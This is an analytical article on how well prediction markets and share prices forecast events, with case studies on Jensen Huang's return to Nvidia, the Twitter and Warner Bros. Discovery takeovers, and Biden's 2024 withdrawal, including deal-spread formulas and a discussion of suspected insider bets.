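| Monday 16 November | Reports of comeback talks | Return "by next year" 40% | Down another 2% before the opening, to just over $158 |
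| Friday 20 November | Fears of an AI bubble | Huang as next chief about 11% | Nasdaq down more than 5% |
| Monday 23 November | Huang returns | Huang from about 17% to nearly 100% | Up 34.8% by mid-morning |

On 9 November, the stock fell sharply while traders on Polymarket thought Huang would probably stay. Both reactions could be right, because an inquiry involving suspected espionage could hurt Nvidia whoever ran the company. Martin reports that at least one customer was already holding back a purchase. A week later, the chance of a return on Polymarket had apparently risen from 31% to 40%, while the stock had fallen.

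An investor would have struggled to work out Huang's chances from Nvidia's stock, because estimates of his value to the company are too far apart to be much use. These estimates assume that the stock was worth a fixed percentage more with him in charge. If investors thought on Wednesday night that he had a 13.5% chance of leaving, which was the prediction market's price from the day before, then the stock's 5% fall on Thursday implies that he was worth about 6% of the company. If Wednesday's report had already raised that chance to 80%, the same fall implies 25%. The stock's 34.8% jump on his return, starting from a 17% chance of returning, implies about 42%.

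Other news probably explains a good part of the jump. Technology stocks had plunged on Friday and rebounded on Monday, and *Fortune* reported that Nvidia's directors had decided Huang posed no national security risk. The stock price was a better measure than the event contracts of how much the affair mattered to Nvidia. The contracts were more useful for estimating whether Huang would return, although their forecast was poor.

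### The trades before the announcement

At 4:10:46 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday, one or more buyers bought 300,000 Yes shares in Huang on Kalshi within one second, for $39,000. Nvidia's filing became public at 8:57 the next morning, and the shares paid $300,000. The filing dated the reinstatement to Sunday, and Trump told CNBC that he had persuaded the board that day. Shalev, who reported the purchase, argues that only people around Trump or the board could have known about the reinstatement on Sunday.

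That may be true, but a buyer at 13 cents did not need a tip. Including Kalshi's fee, the purchase was worthwhile for anyone who put Huang's chances above about 14%. An outsider could easily have believed they were that high, because newspapers had been reporting on a comeback for a week. The timing is suspicious because the purchase came before Trump's public post, but spending the whole $39,000 in one second would have been a conspicuous way to act on a tip.

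The price rose over the weekend from about 11 cents at Friday's close to about 17 just before the announcement, which suggests that any leak had not spread far. As in the OpenAI case, heavy buying by people who knew the outcome should have pushed the price much higher. A few insiders who had limited money or feared being caught could still have made small trades without moving it further.

Bubblemaps, a firm that analyzes blockchain records, grouped 16 Polymarket accounts into two "suspicious clusters", according to a *Wall Street Journal* passage quoted in Raw Story's *'Time to shut them down'* (2026). All 16 bet only on Nvidia markets and started within minutes of receiving money. Five received their money on 16 November and the other eleven on the Monday of Huang's return, hours before the announcement. Together the accounts made more than $340,000, or about $350,000 according to The Defiant's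 *Bubblemaps Flags Bets Ahead of Huang's Nvidia Return* (2026).

The bets on both dates may have an innocent explanation. On 16 November the press was widely reporting Huang's comeback talks, and by Monday morning Trump had made his post. A story this big attracts newcomers, whose accounts are new and have no other bets. It is also easy to find suspicious-looking accounts by searching among the winners. Nobody has published a count of the new accounts that bet on Buck or Kress and lost, which would show how unusual the 16 accounts were.

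One of the accounts is harder to explain as a newcomer with a hunch. Soon after 2 a.m. on Monday, its owner began betting that Huang would return by the end of November, at 3 cents, and by the end of December, at 10 cents, spending nearly $2,700 in total. The account collected about $49,000, according to Verbalaitis. Someone who only expected Huang to return at some point would have had little reason to choose a deadline eight days away, except that it offered the longest odds. The small stake is consistent with either a cautious insider or a gambler. Bubblemaps had grouped the accounts because their trading patterns were similar, but it had no evidence of payments between them, and the *Journal* could not identify their owners. Statistical tests for informed trades also help little when an account has bet on only one story.

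Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, pointed to further accounts. One had been idle for almost a year before its owner bet about $18,000 that Nvidia would not announce a successor by the end of the year, and cashed out for more than $128,000. The owner could have made that bet without knowing the board's plans for Huang, since it would also have won if the search had run into January, as searches for a chief executive often do. Huang's reinstatement evidently did not count as naming a successor under that contract, even though Kalshi paid out on him as the next chief executive. Another account placed a similar bet of more than $20,000, along with over $8,000 on Huang's return by 31 December, and received around $200,000 in total.

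### Edwin Dorsey's bet

The Kalshi trader "Kenobi" has come forward. On 3 December Bloomberg identified him as Edwin Dorsey, a 28-year-old former hedge fund worker who had founded a newsletter investigating companies. He made $927,769 on the Nvidia markets, more than twice the combined profit of the 16 accounts that Bubblemaps flagged.

*Edwin Dorsey Kalshi Nvidia Profits* (Haines, 2026) breaks that profit down into about $878,000 from a stake of roughly $130,000 on Huang's reinstatement and $49,000 from bets against Cook and Haas. The first two figures imply that Dorsey bought about a million Yes shares at an average of just under 13 cents. Plenty of trading took place around that price, so the average does not link him to the one-second purchase or any other particular trade.

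Dorsey told Bloomberg he had relied on two public clues, according to TheFutureParty's *Kalshi's Kenobi Reveals Himself* (2026). Nvidia's executives looked displeased in photographs from a company meeting about Huang's removal, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, seemed to change his tone about Huang in television interviews.

The second clue is stronger. In mid-November, *Fortune* had quoted Bessent as saying that if Nvidia were a bank, many of its executives would be removed. If he later sounded friendlier, that was useful evidence about the government's attitude, and any television viewer could have noticed it. The faces are weaker evidence, because executives at such a meeting might have been unhappy about the scandal or the stock price without wanting Huang back. At 13 cents, however, Dorsey only needed to think that the clues made a return somewhat more likely than other traders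 believed.

Outsiders cannot check whether these were his reasons at the time. Traders who studied the same photographs and lost money don't get profiled, so the public hears mainly from people whose reasoning worked. His profits of almost $2 million in 2026 give his account some support, although nearly half came from this episode. His early success came in "mention markets", where people bet on which words a public figure will say, which takes a rather different skill. Nothing published so far suggests that he had a tip.

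Before he gave his explanation, an anonymous profit of more than $900,000 on a secret board decision would have looked like the clearest sign of a leak in the whole affair. If his account is true, the biggest known winner was an outsider who followed public information closely. Investigators looking at the other winning trades can therefore learn very little from the size of the profit, and more from when the buyers traded and whom they know.

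CBS News' *Kalshi trader won $927,000 predicting Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia* reports that Dorsey is now betting that Huang will stay. Haines puts the new stake at nearly $64,000 and quotes Dorsey as saying that prices implying a 50% chance of a departure by the end of 2027 are "too high". On 9 November, before Huang resigned, Kalshi's traders put the chance of a departure by the same date at 52%.

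### Calls for an inquiry

On 24 November Public Citizen called for an investigation into the trades. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, conceded that the bettors might have been lucky, but thought the timing raised enough questions to justify an inquiry. Kalshi can check which customer placed the Sunday order, and investigators could compare that name with the list of people who knew about the board's decision. On Polymarket, they would first have to find out who owned the accounts.

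Neither exchange appears to have announced an inquiry by early December, nor does the CFTC. Exchanges sometimes review such trades without announcing it. In October, Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026) reported that Kalshi was reviewing those small bets, citing a person familiar with the matter. The CFTC had one commissioner, Mike Selig, instead of the usual five when Huang returned. White reports that Trump had nominated two more on 12 November, the day Huang resigned.

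## Takeovers: Twitter in 2022 and Warner Bros. Discovery in 2025 and 2026

Nvidia's stock was a poor guide to Huang's chances of returning because nobody knew what the company was worth with or without him. In a takeover bid, the bidder names a price, so investors know what they will receive if the deal closes and only have to estimate what the shares will be worth if it fails. The target's share price then works much like the price of an event contract, usually with far more money invested.

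### The deal-spread formula

Suppose a buyer offers D dollars a share in cash, the shares would fall to F without a deal, and investors give the deal a probability p of closing. If they ignore risk and the time they have to wait, they will pay

P = pD + (1 − p)F, which gives p = (P − F)/(D − F).

With an offer of $50, a no-deal value of $30 and a current price of $45, the implied probability is 75%. The $5 gap between the offer and the current price is the deal spread. Specialists called merger arbitrageurs buy shares in takeover targets to collect it.

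Anyone can look up D and P, but F is a guess. The effect of a small error in it is

dp/dF = −(1 − p)/(D − F).

In the example, raising F by a dollar lowers the implied probability by about 1.25 points. If the deal looked 95% likely, the same increase would lower it by only 0.25 points. The formula is therefore least reliable when a deal is in real doubt, when people most want an answer.

The formula also doesn't account for the delay before shareholders are paid. At an interest rate of 4%, a certain $50 payment due in a year is worth about $48 today, which the formula would convert into a 90% chance that the deal closes. Hopes of a higher rival bid can cause the opposite error by pushing the share price above D and the implied probability above 100%. A buyer may also negotiate a lower price, in which case the deal closes but shareholders receive less than D.

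### Musk's offer for Twitter

Elon Musk agreed in April 2022 to buy Twitter for $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion. Axios' *Adventures with Twitter merger-arb math* (2022) describes an early disagreement over how likely the share price implied the deal was to close. In May the shares fell to $46.75, roughly halfway between the offer and $39.31, their price before Musk revealed that he owned a large stake. Using $39.31 as F, the share price if the deal failed, gives a 50% chance of closing. Professional arbitrageurs thought the market-implied chance was nearer 65%, which requires an F of about $33. Their estimate was better supported, because technology shares had dropped sharply since Musk revealed his stake and Twitter would probably have dropped with them.

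On Friday 8 July Musk announced that he was ending the agreement, and Twitter's board said it would sue to enforce it. The shares had closed at $36.81 that day and later fell as low as $32.52, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard. On 4 October Musk agreed to go ahead at the original price. The table applies the formula to these prices under three assumptions about F.

| Date in 2022 | Share price | F = $20 | F = $25 | F = $30 |
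|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July, before Musk's announcement | $36.81 | 49% | 40% | 28% |
| July low | $32.52 | 37% | 26% | 10% |
| 3 October, the day before the reversal | $42.54 | 66% | 60% | 52% |
| 4 October, at the close | $52.00 | 94% | 92% | 91% |

The old price of $39.31 doesn't work as F here because it gives a negative probability at the July low. Even the three plausible values of F give probabilities ranging from 10% to 37%. By the evening of 4 October, the choice of F hardly affects the result. The deal closed on 27 October.

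The direction of the July move is easier to interpret than its level. On the first trading day after Musk's announcement, Sosnick (2022), in *Full Employment (For M&A Litigators)*, noted that the shares were down only about 8% and concluded that investors had already allowed for a significant chance that the deal would not close at $54.20. The table supports that conclusion, because the chance of closing at that price was no higher than 50% before the announcement under any of the three assumptions.

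Some of the doubt was about the price Musk would pay. Suppose investors thought that, if he completed the purchase, he was equally likely to pay $54.20 or $44.20. The average payment would then be $49.20. With F at $25, the chance of a deal at either price would be 31% at the July low, instead of 26%.

### What the forecasters thought about Twitter

On Metaculus' *Will Elon Musk acquire over 50% of Twitter by December 31, 2022?* (2022), 752 people made forecasts, and the community forecast ended at 99%. Over the life of the question, however, the community scored −19.9, worse than the zero that a constant 50% forecast would have earned. On the site's logarithmic scale, a constant forecast of about 44% would have earned the same score as the community. That is close to the probability implied by Twitter's share price for much of the summer, so the forecasters do not appear to have seen anything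 that investors had missed. The question could also have resolved No if a long court case had delayed the acquisition past the deadline, even if Musk eventually had to pay.

A TradingView user made another estimate from an options position that risked $0.45 for a payoff of $1.25, dividing the first number by the second to get a 36% chance of a buyout. That is right if the $1.25 includes the original stake. If the $1.25 is profit on top of the stake, the break-even probability is 26%. The user also warned that the gap between buying and selling prices was around 25%, which makes either figure very rough.

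Traders also bet on whether Musk would become Twitter's chief executive, which was a separate question from whether he would buy the company. In July, commenters on Astral Codex Ten tried to reconcile the two kinds of contract. One recalled that when the deal had seemed almost certain, traders gave him only about a 50% chance of taking the job. One contract, listed by Accrue (2022), required him to be chief executive by 30 September, and an announcement was not enough. Under those terms it should have resolved No, even though Musk bought the company four weeks later, so its price would have been a poor forecast of the takeover.

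That contract drew $52,000 in trading. According to Fortune (2022), the investor Carl Icahn had built up a stake in Twitter worth more than $500 million, nearly 10,000 times as much, and made about $250 million when the shares jumped in October. Investors with that much at stake could afford to pay lawyers to study the merger agreement.

### How accurate deal spreads are

Studies of many takeovers suggest that target share prices carry information about the outcome. Brown and Raymond (1986), in *Risk Arbitrage and the Prediction of Successful Corporate Takeovers*, applied essentially the formula above, with an earlier share price as F. They found that, well before the result, investors could distinguish bids that would succeed from bids that would fail. Samuelson and Rosenthal (1986), in *Price Movements as Indicators of Tender Offer Success*, found that the forecasts implied by target prices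 improved as the decision approached.

The implied probabilities are probably a little too low on average. *Characteristics of Risk and Return in Risk Arbitrage* (Mitchell and Pulvino, 2001) examined 4,750 US merger offers from 1963 to 1998. Investors who bought the targets earned about 4% a year more than the paper's measure of risk would justify, even after trading costs. If deal spreads were fair, there would be no such profit. But these investors did badly when the stock market fell sharply, so part of the spread is payment for taking losses at a bad time. A reader could reasonably treat a 90% implied probability as about 92%, but not as a certainty.

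### The leaks before the Warner deal

Investors can price in much of a takeover before anyone announces it, as they did with Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of HBO and CNN. The shares closed at $12.54 on 10 September 2025. The next day *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Paramount was preparing a bid, and the shares rose 29%. On 20 November the *New York Times* reported that Netflix, Comcast and Paramount had all made offers. Early on 5 December, Bloomberg Law's *Warner Bros. Begins Exclusive Deal Talks With Netflix* (2025) reported the talks, citing unnamed people familiar with them.

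Netflix and Warner announced their agreement later that day, at $27.75 a share in cash and stock. The news added little to Warner's share price. Benzinga's *Netflix Did Strike $82.7 Billion Warner Bros. Discovery Deal* (2025) gives a price of $25.06 before the market opened, up 2%, which implies a previous close of about $24.54. By that close, the shares had already risen nearly four-fifths of the way from $12.54 to $27.75.

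Such run-ups are normal before takeovers. *Merger Announcements and Insider Trading Activity* (Keown and Pinkerton, 1981) found that about half the rise in a target's share price came before the announcement, and blamed insider trading. *Stock Trading Before the Announcement of Tender Offers* (Jarrell and Poulsen, 1989) attributed much of the rise to press rumors instead, which explained run-ups better than anything else it tested. *Informed Options Trading Prior to Takeover Announcements* (Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam, 2019) found unusual options trading before about a quarter of US takeovers. Insiders are a likelier explanation for that trading, because a short-lived option is an odd purchase for someone who doesn't know when a bid might come.

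Warner's run-up fits the press explanation better, at least for the large jump in September. Most buyers that day only needed to read the news. But the reporters relied on people who knew about confidential talks, so the information still came from insiders.

Run-ups also distort the deal-spread formula when F is the share price from the day before the announcement. Warner closed at $27.61 on 18 December. If Netflix's offer was worth $28.75 in total, setting F to the pre-announcement price of $24.54 gives a 73% chance that the offer would succeed, while setting it to the September price of $12.54 gives 93%.

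### Netflix against Paramount

The total value of Netflix's offer was disputed. Netflix wanted only the studios and the streaming business, and Warner's shareholders would have kept a stake in the cable channels. On 8 December, Paramount offered $30 a share in cash for the whole company and took its bid directly to the shareholders. Paramount's chief operating officer valued the cable stake at $1 a share, citing Wall Street estimates, according to Fortune (2025). A Morningstar analyst quoted in the same article thought small differences in price mattered less than which buyer regulators would approve.

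With two bidders, the formula becomes

P = p(N)D(N) + p(P)D(P) + (1 − p(N) − p(P))F,

where N stands for Netflix and P in brackets for Paramount. A single share price cannot determine two probabilities. Take the $27.61 close on 18 December, value Netflix's offer at $28.75 and set F at $12.54. The price fits a 93% chance of a Netflix deal and none of a Paramount deal. It fits an 86% chance of a Paramount deal and none of a Netflix deal equally well.

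Bloomberg Law's *Warner Bros. Falls Below Netflix Offer as Bidding War Hopes Cool* (2025) interpreted Warner's closing share price as a sign that Netflix was winning. That was a sensible inference because Warner had just told shareholders to reject Paramount's bid and the shares had fallen 2.1%. The price itself mainly showed that investors expected somebody to buy the company.

Event contracts let traders bet directly on the missing question. The table's first row comes from Jain (2025), *Will Warner Bros Discovery Be Acquired By Paramount Or Netflix?*, and the second from Kalshi. The next three come from Gallagher, who writes for Kalshi's news site. The prices for the morning of 26 February come from Jain (2026), *Who Will Acquire Warner Bros, Paramount Or Netflix?*, and the last row from Prediction Hunt's *Paramount's takeover odds skyrocket to 86% as Netflix withdraws*.

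| Date | News | Paramount | Netflix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Paramount has made its $30 bid | Polymarket 49% | Polymarket 36% |
| Early 2026 | Paramount plans to nominate Warner directors | Kalshi 24%, by December | Kalshi 69% |
| Mid-February | Warner reopens talks with Paramount | Kalshi 51% | Kalshi 38% |
| Later that week | Reuters reports that Netflix could raise its offer | Kalshi 45% | Kalshi 45% |
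| After the revised bid | Paramount offers $31 | Kalshi 67%, then 61% | Kalshi 30% |
| 26 February, morning | Warner is weighing the $31 offer | Kalshi 56%, Polymarket 46% | Kalshi 36%, Polymarket 37% |
| After Netflix withdraws | Paramount is the only bidder left | Kalshi 87%, Polymarket 84% | Out of the contest |

Polymarket's traders correctly favored Paramount early, but they had bet only $27,045 in total, so their forecast deserves little credit. Kalshi's traders strongly favored Netflix at the start of the year. They later shifted toward Paramount, but on the morning of 26 February they still gave it only a 56% chance. Netflix dropped out within about a day. The 56% forecast was reasonable, because Netflix had the money to bid again and its directors had to decide whether to.

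Gallagher links the February switch to a *New York Times* report on Tuesday that Warner would restart talks, but Paramount had already taken the lead on Sunday. Traders may have been responding to Paramount's improved terms, to criticism of the Netflix deal from the investment firm Pentwater, or to an earlier leak, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which.

Some of Kalshi's prices also seem to contradict each other. When the two bidders were level at 45%, Gallagher reported a 55% chance that Paramount would acquire Warner before December, but Paramount could not be more likely to buy the company by December than to buy it at all. The wording probably explains the difference. An earlier article describes the December contract as one on the *announcement* of a deal, and Paramount might well sign an agreement and then fail to get it approved.

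Warner Bros. Discovery's share price gave evidence of whether bids would rise, which contracts on the winner could not. On 19 February the shares traded just below $29, and Bloomberg Law's *Warner Bros. Trading Suggests Market Expects Sweetened Offer* (2026) interpreted this as a bet that one of the bidders would pay more. Paramount had indicated that week that it could raise its offer to $31, and it did so within days.

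### The fight over closing the deal

Paramount and Warner signed an agreement in late February at $31 a share, so investors could use the simple formula again. In June the shares sank to $26.24, according to the finance site Parameter, leaving a deal spread of about 18% on a takeover that was supposed to close by the end of September. Three or four months' interest explains only about one percentage point of that spread. The implied chance of closing was 74% with F at $12.54, and 57% with F at $20, which allows for Netflix or another bidder returning. Polymarket's traders had put Paramount's chance at 74% on 18 May, according to Orrery's *Will Paramount close Warner Bros acquisition?* (2026).

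The threat to the merger came from a dozen state attorneys general, who sued in July to block it. The California Attorney General announced on 24 July, in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Deal Halting Warner Bros./ Paramount Merger* (2026), that the companies would not merge until a court ruled or until 1 June 2027. Stelter reported for CNN that the merger agreement itself would expire on 4 June, and that the two sides could still settle.

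Four days later, Kalshi's traders gave the deal a 70% chance of closing before July 2027 but only a 22% chance of closing in 2026, according to Pythia's *Warner Bros. insiders are quietly rooting against their own sale* (2026). The difference implies a 48% chance of a closing in the first half of 2027. The newsletter instead took the prices to mean a closing in the second half, which the 70% contract did not cover.

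Warner's share price contained very little information about when the deal would close. Paramount had promised shareholders an extra 25 cents a share for every quarter of delay after 30 September, according to Webull's *Paramount Delays Warner Bros. Deal to June 2027 Amid Legal Fight*. That is about 3.2% a year on $31, nearly enough to make up for lost interest, so investors who were sure of the deal had little reason to care about the date. The event contracts were a better guide to the date, but their forecast was poor.

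By 31 August the shares had risen to $28.77, which implied an 80% to 88% chance of closing with the same two values of F. On Sunday 20 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Paramount and California were in advanced settlement talks. StockStory's *Warner Bros. Discovery (WBD) Shares Skyrocket, What You Need To Know* (2026) reports that the shares rose 9.9% on Monday to about $30.55. With F at $12.54, the rise increased the implied chance of closing from 83% to 98%.

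It is unclear how much of the rise came from the leak. The article appeared at 12:45 p.m. and describes the deal as unsigned, but *Paramount reaches historic settlement with states, clearing way for WBD deal* (Fischer, 2026) had already reported the settlement at 12:31. The merger closed on 6 October (ABC News, *Paramount and Warner Bros are now one Hollywood giant*, 2026), almost three months before the deadline of the 2026 contract, which had traded at 22% in July. Traders may have taken the court timetable too literally and underestimated the chance of a settlement.

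### When a contract adds something

For a single cash offer that should close soon, an event contract adds little information beyond the share price. Thousands of investors have already studied the deal, and the price of a small contract will mostly reflect their conclusion. The contract becomes useful when several bidders are competing, when the date matters, or when F is so uncertain that the share price is consistent with almost any probability of the deal closing.

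Rearranging the formula gives Warner's value without a deal, F = (P − pD)/(1 − p). Polymarket's 74% from May and the June share price of $26.24 imply a value of $12.69 a share, close to the price before the bidding started. This estimate is fragile, partly because the two prices are from different weeks. Lowering the probability to 70% raises F to $15.13.

Event contract markets are usually too small for arbitrageurs to align them with share prices by trading one against the other. A fund that owned a million Warner shares in June stood to lose $13.7 million if the price returned to $12.54. The total bet on Kalshi and Polymarket in late February was about $2.2 million, so the fund could not have hedged that loss there. Discrepancies between contract prices and share prices can therefore last, and the share price usually deserves more weight in judging whether a deal will close.

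A private target has no daily share price to put into the formula. Its shares may change hands in occasional private sales, but the last price can be months old, and the company may restrict who can buy. The buyer's shares are a poor substitute because they can fall even as the deal becomes more likely. On the day the Warner settlement made the takeover nearly certain, Warner closed up 11% while Paramount closed down 3%. Dunsmith (2026), in *Paramount reaches settlement with states on $110B WBD deal, sending shares soaring*, suggests that Paramount's fall may have been due to how it planned to raise the money.

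An event contract may then provide the only public price on the takeover. A mistaken or manipulative trader can also distort that price more easily, because nobody can check it against a share price backed by billions of dollars.

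## The United States, July 2024: Joe Biden leaves the presidential race

President Joe Biden had effectively won the Democratic nomination for a second term when he debated Donald Trump on 27 June 2024. He was 81, and his faltering performance started a fight among Democrats over whether he should stay in the race. On Sunday 21 July, at 1:46 p.m. Eastern time, he announced his withdrawal, and 27 minutes later he endorsed his vice president, Kamala Harris. A candidate has no share price to check event contracts against, but traders had plenty of public information because Democrats had argued openly about Biden for more than three weeks.

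Polymarket's main contract paid out if Biden withdrew before election day, 5 November. According to Accrue's *Biden drops out of presidential race?*, it also did so if "extenuating circumstances" stopped him from continuing, so death or a serious illness would have counted. Trading in the contract totalled $21.1 million, nearly 60 times as much as in the one on Sam Altman's return to OpenAI.

### The price at each turn

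Reports of the price just before the debate range from 19%, in The Post Millennial's *Betting market shows high probability of Biden dropping out of presidential race*, to about 25%, in Fox Business' *What are the odds of Biden dropping out?*. Rounding and the time of day could explain most of the difference.

The table uses the lower figure and follows the contract to the end. The prices for the debate and the next day come from Tapscott's *Forget the pundits and polls* (2024) and Axios' *Cryptocurrency traders bet strongly against Biden after debate* (2024). The 3 July prices come from Cryptonewz's *Biden's Odds of Dropping Out Jump to 55% on Polymarket* (2024) and CoinDesk's *Biden's Odds of Dropping Out Surge to Almost 80% on Polymarket* (2024). The 5 July price comes from CoinDesk's *Biden's Odds on Polymarket Little Changed After ABC TV Interview* (2024), the 8 July price from Fox Business,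 and the 10 July prices from Burrowes' *Implied Probability Of Biden Dropping Out Spikes After Pelosi Comments*. The later prices come from The Block's *Polymarket bettors push odds of President Biden dropping out of the race* (2024), Cryptonewz's *Biden Dropout Chances Rise to 68% After Covid Diagnosis* (2024) and The Post Millennial.

| Date in 2024 | News | Price of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | The day before the debate | 19% |
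| 27 June | The debate ends | 34% |
| 28 June | Reactions to the debate | 44% |
| 3 July, early | Barack Obama is privately worried, the *Washington Post* reports | 55% |
| 3 July, later | Biden is weighing his future, the *New York Times* reports; the White House denies it | Nearly 80% |
| 5 July | Biden gives ABC News an interview | 65% |
| 8 July | Biden tells Democrats in Congress that he is staying | 45% |
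| 10 July | Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, hints on television that he should go | From about 30% to over 50% |
| 16 July | Three days after a gunman shoots at Trump | About 33% |
| 18 July, early | Biden has Covid | 68% |
| 18 July, midday | Biden could leave as soon as the weekend, according to press reports | About 80% |
| 18 July, evening | More Democrats urge him to go | 92% |
| 19 July | The campaign chair says he is "absolutely" staying | 70% |

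The attempt on Trump's life probably eased the pressure on Biden. Rowe (2024), in *Trump victory odds on crypto markets jump to 72% post-shooting*, reports that Trump's chance of winning the election rose from 60% to 72% and that Biden's also rose slightly. Only one candidate can win, so traders must have lowered the odds of other possible candidates, including Biden's potential replacements. That fits the fall in the withdrawal price between 10 and 16 July, though other news in those six days may also have contributed.

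Some reports for mid-July seem to conflict because the price moved so fast. Prices of 68%, 80% and 92% all date from Thursday 18 July. Cryptonewz reported a record high of 70% that morning, although CoinDesk had reported nearly 80% two weeks earlier. The earlier peak may have been too brief to appear on a chart with one price per hour or per day.

The drop from 92% to 70% looks like a mistake by traders. The odds of withdrawal fell from about 11.5:1 to 2.3:1. If the campaign chair's denial was the only reason, traders treated it as about five times more likely if Biden was staying than if he was leaving. But a campaign has to deny that its candidate is leaving until he announces it, so the denial was almost no evidence that he was staying. Either traders gave it far too much weight or 92% had been too high.

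### Withdrawal, nomination and date

Other contracts covered related but different events. Polymarket also had a contract on who would win the Democratic nomination, and Biden could have won it in August and withdrawn in September. If W is the event that he withdraws before the election and N the event that he wins the nomination, then

P(W and N) ≥ P(W) + P(N) − 1.

The next table applies this to prices from about the same time. The nomination price for 28 June comes from Cryptonewz's *Trump's Odds of Victory Surge to 67% on Polymarket Post-Presidential Debate* (2024). The first and fourth prices come from CoinDesk's *Polymarket Bettors Put Nearly $80M on Biden's Democratic Chances*. CoinDesk dates the 90% price only to "the end of June", but it must be from before the debate if Biden was down to 70% the morning after.

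| Date in 2024 | Biden withdraws | Biden wins the nomination | Least chance that he does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 19% | 90% | 9% |
| 28 June | 44% | 70% | 14% |
| 5 July | 65% | 42% | 7% |
| 16 and 17 July | 33% | 80% | 13% |
| 19 July | 70% | 32% | 2% |

On 17 July, four days before Biden withdrew, the 80% price on his nomination suggested that he had survived, but the withdrawal contract still implied about a one-in-three chance that he would leave. Both prices could be right only if he had at least a 13% chance of accepting the nomination and then leaving. That seems too high, since no major party's presidential nominee had ever withdrawn, and the risk that a man of 81 would die before the election was only about 2%. The prices were a day apart, which may explain some of the gap. However, Cryptonewz reported the same 13-point gap on 3 July between two prices quoted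 together, 55% for a withdrawal at any time and 42% for one before the party's convention.

The same distinction explains a low estimate from 1 July. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Markets Suggest Replacing Biden* that markets gave about a 25% chance that the party would replace Biden. That is close to the 30% implied by the nomination contract, though far below the 44% withdrawal price from three days earlier.

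Contracts with earlier deadlines were harder to get right. Metaculus' *Biden announces drop-out before July 15 2024?* resolved No six days before he withdrew, so a forecaster who was sure Biden would withdraw could still have lost points. Struct lists $2 million in Polymarket trading on a withdrawal by the end of July and $585,000 on a withdrawal on 21 July. The main contract was a poor guide to the date. If the daily risk of withdrawal was constant, a 19% chance over the 132 days from 26 June implies about a 4% chance that he would leave by 21 July.

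### Foresight before the debate

The best evidence of foresight comes from before the debate. Axios' *Prediction markets notch an important win with Biden's drop out* reports that the withdrawal contract opened at 22.5% in September 2023. By 1 May it had fallen to 13%, according to The Post Millennial, slightly above the roughly 11% expected from the passage of time alone. If the daily risk had stayed the same after that, the price would have been about 9% on the eve of the debate. It was 19%, so traders had come to think a withdrawal considerably more likely during May and June.

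Traders thought Biden was more likely to withdraw than many commentators would have said. DL News, in a profile of the trader Domer, described his $44,000 bet that Biden would stay in the race as "a pretty safe bet". If the conventional estimate of the chance of withdrawal was 5%, the traders' estimate was about four times as high, which is modest evidence that they had judged the situation better.

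They could do so using public information. Biden's age was well known, and Axios' *Victory lap* (2024) points out that Axios reporters had covered it since at least September. Alexander admitted that he had dismissed the warnings because Republicans had been making similar claims for at least five years and Biden had always done well enough at the next big event.

Political bias could also have produced a high price, since traders who disliked Biden may have bet on his exit without foreseeing it. Alexander argued that Polymarket and PredictIt, a smaller exchange for political bets, usually overestimated Republicans' chances. An analyst quoted by CoinDesk warned that Polymarket's traders might share the politics of the cryptocurrency world, where Biden was unpopular.

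### Reading the news after the debate

From the debate onward, traders mostly followed the news, and each large rise in the table has an obvious public cause. On 10 July, for instance, the price jumped after Pelosi's remarks on a morning television show. That day, the actor George Clooney also called on Biden to withdraw, and Senator Richard Blumenthal said he was "deeply concerned", a day after supporting him. Newspaper readers knew that Biden was in more trouble than the day before, but the price also gave an estimate of how much more, which few reporters would have offered.

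Polling models gave no such estimate, because they forecast who would win the election and assumed Biden would be the nominee. Dividing Biden's market price for winning the election by his price for winning the nomination gives a comparable figure, his chance of winning if nominated. Before the debate, this was 33/90, or 37%. MNI's *Nate Silver's Election Forecast Bullish On Trump* reports that Silver's new model gave Trump a 66% chance, leaving about 34% for Biden, while the forecasting site 538 called the race a toss-up. Traders therefore roughly agreed with Silver's model.

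By 5 July the same calculation gives 11/42, or 26%. That day Silver (2024), in *The broken leg problem*, wrote that his model was pessimistic about Biden but that "the reality is probably worse". Polls take days to conduct, so a model based on them was bound to lag behind the debate. Traders could adjust at once, but so could Silver when he used his own judgment. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that from 1 July to the election, poll-based models almost always gave Trump a lower chance than Polymarket did. Trump won, which supports the traders' higher estimates, but this was only one election.

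Immediate price moves did not always last. Tsang and Yang (2026), in *Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets*, used individual trades to follow Trump's price on Polymarket from two hours before each shock to four hours after it. His price rose by up to 11 cents around the debate but ended the period only 2 cents higher. After the shooting, it also rose by about 11 cents, and it stayed up.

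When Biden withdrew, Trump's price fell by at most 4 cents and ended about 2 cents lower, despite very heavy trading. One reason is that traders had already allowed for a replacement, and Harris's price had been rising well before 21 July. If they had put the chance of withdrawal at 80%, only a fifth of the effect would have been left, so a 2-cent fall would mean they thought Trump's chances were ten points worse against a replacement. But Tsang and Yang also found that buying and selling were unusually balanced, which suggests that traders disagreed about whether the change would hurt Trump. The small movement is therefore weak evidence that they had foreseen the withdrawal.

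Polymarket's price for a Biden withdrawal reached 100% only minutes before the media covered the announcement, according to a correction on X. The correction said the company had confused time zones when it originally claimed a lead of hours. Biden announced his decision on X, so traders could have read his post before news sites reported it. CoinDesk's article mentions the correction, but its summary still says that traders predicted the withdrawal hours early.

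### AnonBidenBull

According to Protos' *Polymarket bet settled as Biden becomes second world leader*, the Polymarket account AnonBidenBull lost $1.85 million betting that Biden would win the nomination, and a total of $2 million on three similar bets. Another account, therealbatman, lost nearly $650,000 on the withdrawal contract.

In Wolfers and Zitzewitz's formula, the price is the average of traders' beliefs weighted by wealth, which gives an idea of how much one such trader can distort it. If the other traders believe on average that Biden has a 50% chance, and one trader with a tenth of the money in the market believes it is 90%, the price is 54%. If that trader has 40% of the money, the price is 66%. According to CoinDesk, people bet $51.5 million on or against Biden's nomination, so AnonBidenBull's loss was about 3.5% of the total. The account's share of the money at risk at any one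 time was probably larger, because such totals count the same dollars each time they change hands.

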